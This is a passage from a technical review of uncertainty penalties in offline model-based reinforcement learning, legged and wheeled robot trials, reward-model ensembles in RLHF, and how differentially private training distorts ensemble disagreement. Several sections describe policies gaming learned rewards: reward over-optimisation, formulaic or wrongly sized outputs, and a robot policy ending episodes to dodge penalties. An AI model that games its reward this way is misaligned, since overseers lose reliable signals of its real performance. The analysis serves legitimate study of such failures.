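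Model errors become important again when rollouts get very long. ADM-v2, a method from 2026, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Ni and colleagues report that in its experiments, long rollouts help most when the penalty is strong, and very long rollouts can make the policy worse when the penalty is light. In long rollouts, the penalty may therefore protect against model errors as its inventors intended, even if it mostly served another purpose in short ones.

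### Caution from staying near the data

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also remove the uncertainty penalty. Their method, PSPO, draws simulated steps from ten environment models and weights each model in proportion to e^(−βF). F is the average squared difference between the Bellman targets computed with that model and the current value estimates, over a batch of states and actions. With β = 1 and only two models, a model with F = 1 gets 88 per cent of the weight and a model with F = 3 gets 12 per cent.

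PSPO scores an average of 84 on the 12 usual datasets, about level with the best method in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. It averages 107 on the three expert datasets, where MOPO, MOReL and COMBO did badly in tests by Jackson and colleagues.

It is doubtful that PSPO's weights represent uncertainty about the world. A model gains weight by agreeing with the value function, even when the value function is wrong. On the HalfCheetah datasets for which Lin and colleagues report the weights, the weights were so uneven that the ten models were equivalent to at most about two equally weighted models.

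Lin and colleagues call PSPO "pessimism-free", and it does consistently predict higher returns than it earns. But it still subtracts a penalty from the reward for departing from the recorded behaviour, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. Removing the penalty lowered scores on all 18 datasets, by between 5 and 79 per cent, with the largest loss on the expert data for Walker2d.

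## Trials on physical robots and in language-model training

The benchmark scores come from simulated robots, which can fall over thousands of times without damage. Physical robots are a stricter test, because a failure may break something and no one can look up the true next state. Language-model training is a different kind of test, because the policy exploits errors in a learned reward model rather than in a learned model of the environment.

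### RWM-U: learning to walk from recordings

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, built the system now called RWM-U for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that weighs about 57 kilograms. The system's environment model takes the last 32 states and actions (0.64 seconds) as input and predicts the next state. During training it predicts eight steps in a row, using its earlier predictions as input, so it learns to handle its own errors.

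RWM-U's five ensemble members share most of their weights, and every step of a rollout starts from their average prediction. In the paper, the uncertainty u at each step is the variance of the five means, and the policy trains on MOPO's penalised reward, r − λu. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that the released code uses the standard deviation for u instead, and RWM-U's first author confirmed that this was intended. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so a λ that suits one formula can be ten times too large or too small for the other.

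The policy trains on 4,096 simulated robots at once, for 100 steps at a time. These rollouts are longer than MOPO's, so the penalty is more likely to guard against real model errors.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of λ in simulation, using a model trained on an expert's recordings. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards inside the model, but the robot often fell or failed to walk in the simulator. It walked well with λ at 1 and mostly stood still with λ at 2 or above.

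*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) repeated the penalised training in simulation with its own ensemble. A larger λ narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in the simulator, but also lowered the reward in the model.

Li and colleagues then compared training with and without the penalty on three simulated robots: a Franka arm that reaches for a target, the G1 humanoid and ANYmal D. They used random, medium, expert and mixed recordings for each. According to their charts, training with the penalty did best overall, with the largest lead on the two walking robots, where policies trained without it collided or fell. On the arm, the penalty mattered less when the recordings covered the task well.

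For the hardware trial, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 time steps, on a physical ANYmal D robot. The robot followed random speed commands inside a virtual fence. Before issuing each command, the software predicted where the robot would end up and drew a new command if that position was outside the fence. Li and colleagues trained a policy on the recordings and published a video of the robot walking with it. To their knowledge, no one had previously used an environment model to learn a walking policy from recordings and then run it on a real robot. But they report no scores for the physical robot and did not try an unpenalised policy on it, so the trial shows that the method can work on hardware but not that the penalty was necessary.

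The paper presents the method as a way to do without a physics simulator, but its appendix reports that adding simulated data gave more stable policies that transferred reliably to the robot. The simulated data included labels for when the feet and knees touch the ground. The reward depends on these labels, and the real recordings lack them. The penalty alone was not enough for fully stable training.

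### An independent test of RWM-U's training

Singh trained policies with RWM-U's published code and tested them in a hand-built physics simulation of ANYmal D, not on a physical robot. Policies trained with the published environment model walked but fell in 37 per cent of episodes. Singh could run only 500 rounds of policy training, a fifth of the published number.

Singh also trained new environment models on the small public dataset, which contains 200 seconds of walking. The first models were single networks, which have no disagreement to penalise, and every policy trained in them fell in every episode. Yet these models predicted higher returns for their policies (3.8 to 5.1) than the published model did for its own (2.1). The recordings contain no falls, and the new models almost never predicted one. Rebuilding the model with five members and a disagreement penalty didn't solve the problem,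 as one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

In a further experiment, Singh trained five-member models on six million steps from the physics simulation. The members disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end the simulated episode at once. Over 2,000 rounds of training, the average episode shrank from 228 steps to one. For example, if each step of walking earns 1 and has a penalty of 1.5, then 200 steps lose 100, while falling over on the first step loses only about 0.5. Singh attributes part of the failure to two mistakes in training these models, so the result is weak evidence about RWM-U itself. However, any penalty can have this effect if the policy can end the episode.

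A more accurate model did not reliably give a better policy. Singh adjusted the published model to the test physics in small increments and tested 18 of the versions. All 18 predicted better than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Short-range error was therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a model. In a secondary test, checking whether a policy already known to walk still walked inside each model was more informative.

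Singh also tried using disagreement to decide when to correct rollouts. Whenever disagreement was high, the program replaced the predicted state with the recorded one. This left larger errors than making the same number of corrections at regular intervals.

### Learning directly on a robot

RWM-U lowers the reward where members disagree. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, instead use disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout. They stop it if the uncertainty of a single step exceeds one threshold, or if the total uncertainty of the rollout exceeds another. The second threshold catches a long series of small errors that the first would miss.

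Their method, Infoprop, also changes how the program draws the next state. MOPO draws it from a randomly chosen member, so when the members disagree, the simulated robot moves more randomly than the real one. Infoprop first combines the members into one mean and one noise variance, and then computes

K = noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the members' means)

K is close to 1 if the members agree and close to 0 if their disagreement is much larger than the noise. The program draws a state from a random member and moves it toward the combined mean, leaving a fraction K of the original distance. It then adds just enough noise to bring the total variance back to the predicted noise variance.

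The three members predicted a robot's position as 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The variance of their means is 0.087, so K is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.087), or 0.32. If the program draws 1.7, Infoprop moves it to 1.3 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 1.43 before adding noise. After training on much more data, the members predicted 1.28, 1.30 and 1.32. K is then 0.99, so Infoprop hardly moves a draw of 1.7. The method assumes the combined mean is right wherever the members roughly agree, so it can't correct an error they share.

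In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over unless it keeps balancing. A person first steered it around a track for one minute with the help of an existing controller. The robot then drove with its current policy and sent the data to a computing cluster, which retrained the ensemble and the policy on simulated rollouts. It completed its first lap after six minutes of driving and reached its best performance after 11, averaging 0.5 metres per second compared with 0.15 for the existing controller. It had learned to slip through fast corners in a controlled way, which is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator.

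These are measured results from a physical robot, but they come from a single training run. Subhasish and colleagues did not repeat the run without the uncertainty handling, and the existing controller was not designed for racing. The robot could also collect new data wherever the model was wrong, so the trial provides little evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

### UPSi: restricting single actions

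A penalty influences a policy only during training. The safety filter UPSi (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*) checks each action just before the robot takes it. Using an ensemble to plan several steps ahead, the filter looks for the action closest to the policy's choice that keeps every predicted outcome within the safety limits and leads to a region where a controller can keep the system safe. If the policy's action already meets these conditions, the filter leaves it unchanged.

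The plan must also stay where the ensemble is sufficiently certain. UPSi measures certainty with the same K as Infoprop, averaged over the state dimensions. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter would reject the earlier prediction with K = 0.32 and accept the one with K = 0.99. Like MOReL's threshold, this limit applies however large the predicted reward is. The permitted region can grow as the robot collects data and K rises.

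Frauenknecht and colleagues proved that the range of states UPSi predicts contains every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that wherever K is above the threshold, the predicted noise is never too small and the model's bias is negligible. Disagreement between ensemble members can't confirm the second assumption, because members with the same bias agree. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, where the researchers knew the constants the proof requires, the range contained the outcomes of 100,000 runs.

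The version tested during learning leaves out parts of this calculation and so loses the guarantee. It was run eight times each on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and drone. Learning with UPSi led to fewer safety violations than learning with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble filter with no certainty requirement, and earned about as much reward as learning without a filter. The advantage was larger for the cart-pole and the drone than for the pendulum. There are no hardware results yet, partly because the filter's calculations take too long.

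A related method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a second policy to do the filtering. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that it led to about 100 times fewer failures than methods that only limit the average number of failures. It too lacks a formal guarantee.

### Reward models as the unreliable part

Developers often adapt a language model to people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the second is

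1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂))

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The language model is the policy, and training adjusts it to produce responses with high scores.

In language-model training, the state is the text so far, and each new word changes it in a known way, so no environment model is needed. But the reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy soon writes responses unlike those in the set. The score can then keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, which is called over-optimisation. The reward model usually scores complete responses, so there are no short rollouts to create edge-of-reach states. This makes language models a cleaner test of whether a penalty prevents a policy from exploiting a learned model's errors.

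The standard protection is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the original model. This penalty doesn't depend on how reliable the reward model's scores are, so it restrains good and bad changes alike. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models could indicate which scores are less reliable. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) took the idea of penalising this disagreement directly from MOPO, MOReL and the work of Lu and colleagues.

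The table shows how an ensemble of three reward models might score two responses.

| Score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 3.6 |
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.02 | −0.16 |

Response B has the higher mean because one member scored it highly, but response A ranks higher on all three conservative scores. If all three members gave response B a score of 3.6, it would rank higher under every rule, regardless of its quality.

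Taking the minimum of the members' scores leaves no weight to tune, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that it can be cautious enough to hurt performance. It also requires the members' scores to have a common zero point. Comparisons only determine the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so one member could score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others and still predict the same preferences. The minimum would then always be that member's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

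### Ensembles against over-optimisation in 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, so that they could measure the "true" reward of any response. They used it to compare pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five smaller reward models, mostly of 44 million parameters, on the results. The five models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random initialization of their output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the comparison results to imitate disagreement between people.

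The first tests used best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30 per cent over single reward models, and by up to about 75 per cent when some choices were reversed. With reversed choices, the plain mean led to over-optimisation, but the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance never did.

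Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two conservative scores reduced it but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse.

Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the members disagreed during training with reversed choices. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20 per cent when the reward included a variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed. Results improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but hardly at all from four to five.

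Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and found a limit that the first study could easily have missed. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each combination of size and task. The three tasks were summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

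On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size on the post summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But on the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time, at every size. Models with the same pretraining agreed more and tended to overestimate the same responses. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

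Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members had the same pretraining, and that both worked better than single models. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data, and with a separate language model in case the larger reward model shared the ensemble's errors. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

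Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. All the members rewarded these habits, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. The results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because the judgements were different. Their study reversed some choices at random, which doesn't favour any particular habit, but people's choices may favour one, and every member then learns to favour it too.

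*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved a matching result. Adding reward models removes their independent errors, but if the models share a bias, training converges to the policy that is optimal for their biased average.

### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining every member separately takes a great deal of computation, and members that share pretraining still take up memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that all the reward models have to stay in memory while the policy trains, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) keeps the ensemble but gives the members a shared network with separate output layers, and uses the minimum of their outputs. The 2024 paper that borrowed MOPO's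 penalty adds small sets of trainable weights to one language model and trains them to differ from one another.

These designs share the pretrained network, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful to vary. Such designs may still reduce errors from fine-tuning, but they are unlikely to reveal errors from pretraining.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores and deriving the training reward from that distribution, instead of choosing among the minimum, the mean and the penalised mean. But the distribution can contain the same bias as the single score if it comes from the same comparisons.

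### "Pessimism's Paradox"

The 2023 studies made the reward conservative. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) instead studied policies that start out conservative, and report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that these policies are less safe when they later train against a learned reward.

In one experiment, Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, was trained on a fixed set of preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A setting β controls how closely the policy stays to the original model, and values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 gave three policies. Each policy was then trained further on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. The reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on its own resample of the general preference data. The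 share of correct answers served as the true reward.

Sahoo and colleagues measured reward hacking by dividing the learned and true rewards by their respective initial values, then subtracting the scaled true reward from the scaled learned reward. They summed this difference over all of training, counting only positive values.

| β | Total reward-hacking damage | Average disagreement | Distance from the reward models' training data |
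|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 | not stated |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, so they fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree more. Further training would then exploit the unreliable scores there.

The paper's measurements only partly support this explanation. As predicted, disagreement rose with β and the responses became less varied. But entropy, the paper's measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, fell only slightly, staying between 0.81 and 0.82. During the later training, the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly. The calculation in the paper's appendix implies that entropy should rise or stay the same as β increases. The conservative policy's responses were also slightly more like the reward models' training data,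 although Sahoo and colleagues had expected them to be less like it.

The damage score is also hard to interpret. The gap was negative most of the time, meaning that the true reward had grown more than the learned one. For the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. This could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001, and a later accuracy of 36 per cent would give a gap of that size. The low damage at β = 0.31 may therefore reflect an unlucky first batch rather than a safer policy.

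Three values of β are too few to establish a trend, because the three damage scores would come out in increasing order one time in six even if β had no effect. The later training also used a KL penalty that increased with β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting policies.

Sahoo and colleagues trained the policies on the reward models' average score and measured the models' disagreement without subtracting it from the reward, so the result is not evidence against uncertainty penalties. A fairer comparison would be to retrain the same three policies with the disagreement subtracted, and to repeat each run with several random seeds.

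The broader claim that the most cautious starting policy isn't always the best one for further learning has better support from the robot experiments with HiP3. In those experiments, the best starting policy depended on whether the real task had changed.

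## Theory and experiments: how private training changes disagreement

The members of the ensembles described so far differ because of their random starting weights, the order of the data and sometimes resampling. Differential privacy adds clipping and noise. Clipping biases every member in the same way, so their disagreement doesn't show this bias. The noise is different for each member, which makes them disagree even where data are plentiful.

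### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The standard private version is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google and Meta are among the companies that use it. Each step works as follows:

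1. Draw a random batch of about B records and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/B to every component of the average.
5. Multiply the result by the learning rate η and subtract it from the weights.

After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the average by at most C/B. With σ = 1, the noise is typically as large as this maximum change, so someone who sees the new weights can't confidently tell whether the batch contained that record. For trajectory-level privacy, step 2 clips the combined gradient of a whole episode.

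Each step reveals a little about the data, so ε grows as training goes on. The developer therefore fixes the number of steps and the total ε in advance and chooses the noise to fit. Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, state the rule for the version that uses all n records at every step. For T steps, the noise on each component of the average needs a variance of

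2TC² / (ρn²)

where ρ is another measure of privacy loss. For example, ρ = 0.015 corresponds to ε = 0.93 with δ = 10⁻⁶. Training for four times as many steps requires noise with twice the standard deviation, and so does halving the number of records. The guarantee covers the weights after every step, and no later calculation that uses only these weights can weaken it.

Private training usually reduces accuracy. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives a minimum noise level. In its experiments, models trained with clipping and this minimum noise were substantially less accurate than models trained normally, and the gap persisted across batch sizes and training lengths.

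### Clipping gives every member the same bias

Suppose the members learn the reward of a drug dose from ten patients. Nine of them have a reward of 1, and one, who reacted badly, has a reward of −9, so the average is 0. With a loss of ½(prediction − reward)², each patient's gradient is the prediction minus the reward. Ordinary training stops at a prediction of 0, where the ten gradients cancel out. If C = 1, the bad reaction contributes a gradient of only 1 instead of about 9, and the gradients cancel out at a prediction of 0.89. Apart from the noise, all the members end up near 0.89, so a penalty on disagreement would not stop a policy from choosing a dose that does no good on average.

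Brown and colleagues describe this effect for linear regression in general. Clipping there is equivalent to training on a different loss, which grows in proportion to a large error instead of its square. Private training runs then scatter around the minimum of this changed loss, and their spread does not indicate how far that minimum is from the right answer. A higher clipping limit C reduces this bias but increases the noise in proportion to C. In their experiments on artificial data, the total error could be lowest at a setting that clipped many of the gradients.

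Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that records from underrepresented groups tend to have large gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most. Recorded failures are also often rare, and a cautious policy needs them more than any other data.

### Noise in the two-weight illustration

The two-weight model from the theory section illustrates the effect of the noise, though it is not an experiment. Each member predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Nearly all the records are at (1,0), and no gradient is large enough to be clipped.

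At every step, the data pull a weight back by a fraction of its distance from its best-fitting value. Brown and colleagues show that in linear regression this fraction is the learning rate times the average squared input. With η = 0.1, w₁ moves back by about 10 per cent of its distance. If one record in a hundred is at (0,1), the average of x₂² is 0.01, so w₂ moves back by only 0.1 per cent. If x₂ is zero in every record, the data don't pull w₂ back at all.

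DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every weight, whether or not any record depends on it. Let the noise add a variance of 0.001 to each weight at each step. If the pull is a fraction a, the variance between members settles where the pull removes as much as the noise adds:

variance = 0.001 / (1 − (1 − a)²)

The variance levels off at about 0.005 for a = 10 per cent and 0.5 for a = 0.1 per cent. With no pull, it grows by 0.001 per step without limit. The table shows the variance between members that start from the same weights.

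| Weight | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, plentiful data | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| w₂, one record in a hundred | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| w₂, no data | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |

In one respect this improves on ordinary training, in which the members' disagreement about w₂ depended only on their random starts. With privacy noise, the variance settles about a hundred times higher for the weight with a hundredth of the data, as in a Bayesian posterior. Weight decay also no longer makes the members agree about w₂ when they have no data, because a decay of 0.1 per cent per step would hold the variance near 0.5.

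But the size of the disagreement now depends on the privacy settings. Doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples every number in the table even if the data stay the same, so a λ chosen for one ε is wrong for another. After 100 steps, the members disagree almost as much about a weight with little data as about one with none. The spread still does not depend on the true value of w₂.

As the dataset grows, the noise also shrinks faster than the uncertainty it might be used to measure. Brown and colleagues found that the error due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of records, while the sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of those records, is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Having a hundred times as many records cuts the privacy error to a hundredth and the sampling error to a tenth. Members trained on the same dataset share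 the sampling error, so their disagreement doesn't include it. The confidence intervals that Brown and colleagues build from the spread of private runs therefore cover the best fit to the recorded data, which may differ from the true relationship.

### Retrained private models disagree more

*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measures how often retraining changes a yes-or-no decision. If a share p of the retrained models outputs yes, the paper defines the disagreement as 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if all the models give the same output and 100 per cent if they split evenly.

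For one simple private method, they derived the disagreement exactly. The method trains a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no questions, and then adds noise with standard deviation σ to the finished weights. For an input x of length 1, the share of yes decisions is

p = Φ(score / σ)

where the score is the model's output for x before the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal probability. With a score of 1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increases the disagreement from 9 to 85 per cent. Since σ is inversely proportional to ε in this method, that corresponds to cutting ε to a quarter.

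In their main experiments, Kulynych and colleagues added the noise during training instead. For each of several values of ε, they trained 5,000 logistic regressions on each of four datasets about credit and health. The models differed only in their privacy noise. Without this noise, training has a single best solution, so retrained models would not disagree. On the dataset about couples' choice of contraception, the average disagreement was 51 per cent at ε = 1.75, 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 90 per cent at ε = 0.5.

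One breast-screening dataset includes a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. At ε = 2.5, disagreement about her was about 55 per cent, which means that roughly 84 per cent of the models diagnosed her correctly. At ε = 0.5, disagreement was about 97 per cent. Of the models, 58 per cent called the tumour malignant and 42 per cent benign, so the diagnosis depended almost entirely on the random numbers used in training.

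An ensemble of five could easily miss this disagreement. If each member has an 84 per cent chance of being right about the patient, all five agree in about 40 per cent of ensembles. Kulynych and colleagues proved that 5,000 models are enough to estimate the disagreement about one input to within 8 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of models required grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

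Disagreement can also be much higher for some inputs than the average. The researchers trained 50 neural networks with DP-SGD to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. At ε = 2.2, their average disagreement was 11 per cent, but for one in twenty test pictures it was 81 per cent or more.

Private models are also less accurate, and inaccurate models might disagree for that reason alone. To separate this effect from that of the noise, Kulynych and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 20,000 test points, enough to measure accuracy precisely. They compared models with different values of ε that reached the same minimum accuracy, and looked at the 5 per cent of test points with the most disagreement. Disagreement still depended on ε, and for some points it rose from 0 to 80 per cent while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The noise can therefore cause disagreement directly, and a more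 accurate private method may not reduce it.

This is a problem for an uncertainty penalty, because the penalty would lower the reward of actions that the data cover well. If the extra disagreement were the same everywhere, it would mostly subtract a constant from the reward at each step, but in the experiments it was very uneven. In the contraception data, for instance, models disagreed more about people aged 16 to 30 than about those aged 30 to 40.

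### Overconfident members

Averaging the confidence of several members might still help if each member's confidence matched its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found that this is usually not true of private classifiers. They adapted pretrained networks to three image tasks and four language tasks with ε = 8. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was higher with private training on all seven tasks. On photographs of food, the error rose from 3.5 to 15.4 percentage points while accuracy fell from 82 to 76 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the error rose only from 7.9 to 9.0 points.

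Zhang and colleagues concluded from controlled experiments that clipping is a major cause. For example, suppose ten records have the same input and seven of them are positive. A classifier that predicts a probability p gets a gradient of size 1 − p from each positive record and a gradient of size p, in the opposite direction, from each negative one. Without clipping, these balance at the correct probability, p = 0.7. Clipping with C = 0.2 limits the gradient from each negative record to 0.2, which moves the balance to 7(1 − p) = 3 × 0.2, or p = 0.91. Every member of the ensemble would then predict a probability of 91 per cent where 70 per cent is correct, and again they would all agree.

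Zhang and colleagues studied only classifiers, but the same mechanism would affect the noise that a member of an environment model predicts. Suppose nine recorded outcomes are 1 away from the predicted mean and one is 10 away. The member should predict a variance of 10.9, the average squared error. If training clips each record's gradient with respect to log σ at 1, the member instead learns to predict a variance of about 1.1. A penalty based on the largest predicted noise would then be far too small where outcomes are occasionally very bad.

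Zhang and colleagues improved the calibration of privately trained classifiers with a simple correction, such as dividing all of a classifier's scores by one number. They set aside 10 per cent of the data to train the correction. This training is also private, but it doesn't raise the total ε because each record is used either in the main training or in the correction, never both. On average, the calibration error fell to about a third of its previous value, with little loss of accuracy. The correction also helped on related tasks from outside the training data. However, dividing the scores by one number never changes which class gets the highest score, so it can't restore what clipping removed from the predictions themselves.

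In *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics*, Knolle, Ziller and colleagues (2021) took a more optimistic view of the noise. Langevin dynamics draws posterior samples by adding noise to gradient descent. If the variance of the noise is twice the learning rate, and the learning rate shrinks over time, the weights eventually behave like draws from the posterior. DP-SGD also adds Gaussian noise to each step, so Knolle and colleagues tied its noise level to the learning rate in the same way, with an adjustable multiplier. The idea is plausible because the variance in the two-weight illustration was inversely proportional to the amount of data.

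They tested the method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.5 and on chest X-rays of children with ε = 6.

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: calibration error | X-rays: accuracy | X-rays: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 0.2 | 85.7 | 5.3 |
| DP-SGD | 96.7 | 2.1 | 78.3 | 17.9 |
| Private Langevin | 96.3 | 0.4 | 78.6 | 8.3 |

The improvement did not carry over to larger tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tried private Langevin training a year later, it had higher calibration error than plain DP-SGD on all seven tasks and was less accurate. Knolle and colleagues had also added noise before clipping and let the learning rate decay, so it isn't clear which change produced their result. The posterior interpretation also doesn't account for the bias from clipping. In private training, the required ε determines the size of the noise, which may be far from the size that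 posterior sampling needs.

Even if the interpretation were right, one training run would give only one sample. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't draw further samples once it has used up the privacy budget, and that it finds only one of the many solutions a network might have. They left private deep ensembles to future work.

Another approach is to use a network with fewer weights. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) point out in *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning* that the total noise grows with the number of weights. Their image networks need fewer weights because they use the same ones to recognise a pattern in any orientation. Across the paper's datasets, these networks had a Brier score 17 per cent lower on average than conventional ones.

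### The privacy cost of several members

Each ensemble member trained on the same records reveals something about them, so the privacy loss adds up. Kulynych and colleagues note that even their method of measuring disagreement breaks the privacy guarantee, because it retrains models on the private data. Showing a doctor how much the models disagree about a patient, or withholding a prediction because they disagree, could leak information about the training records.

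Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* that each of M members can use only about ε/√M if the total is to stay at ε. With five members and a total of 1, each member gets about 0.45, which multiplies the noise variance by five under the formula above. In the two-weight illustration, the disagreement would also grow fivefold. Adding members to an ordinary ensemble barely changes its standard deviation, but under a fixed privacy budget the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of members. Alternatively, training can clip each record's gradients jointly across all the members, so that it counts as a single run.

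Rabanser and colleagues tested how well unreliable predictions from private classifiers can be identified. They let a classifier abstain on the images where its prediction was most uncertain, and measured the share of images it could answer while matching the accuracy of an ordinary model on all images. They compared a single private model, an ensemble of five, and the checkpoints of one training run, which are copies of the network saved during training. The checkpoint method abstains on an image if earlier checkpoints often predicted a different class from the final network, and it gives more weight to disagreements late in training. Using the checkpoints causes no extra privacy loss, because the privacy guarantee already covers them.

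| Images | ε | Single model | Ensemble of five | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 7 | 83 | 75 | 86 |
| Clothing | 1 | 65 | 61 | 73 |
| House numbers | 7 | 74 | 69 | 78 |
| House numbers | 1 | 49 | 22 | 59 |
| Traffic signs | 7 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 13 | 10 | 30 |

The numbers are percentages of images answered. In five of the six cases, the ensemble did worse than a single model, although it was among the best methods without privacy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, no method could answer more than 4 per cent of the images. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), still recommends checkpoints for private models.

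Rabanser and colleagues also found that private models can become more confident in a wrong answer as privacy gets stricter. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 points of one class and a single distant point of another. With ordinary training, the model classified the distant point correctly. With ε = 7, 3 and 1, it got the point wrong, and its confidence in the wrong class rose as ε fell. Privacy is meant to work this way, because a guarantee for every individual must limit how much a single record can affect the model. But this means a private environment model can't learn much from a hazard that occurs in only one record.

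### What checkpoints miss

In *Recycling Scraps*, Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the privacy noise affects a prediction by using the spread of the last few checkpoints of one run in place of the spread of separate runs. For a network that predicts the next word in online posts, the confidence intervals from separate runs were always less than twice as wide as those from checkpoints. Each separate run had the full privacy budget, so the comparison favoured the separate runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the checkpoint spread as a reasonable lower bound.

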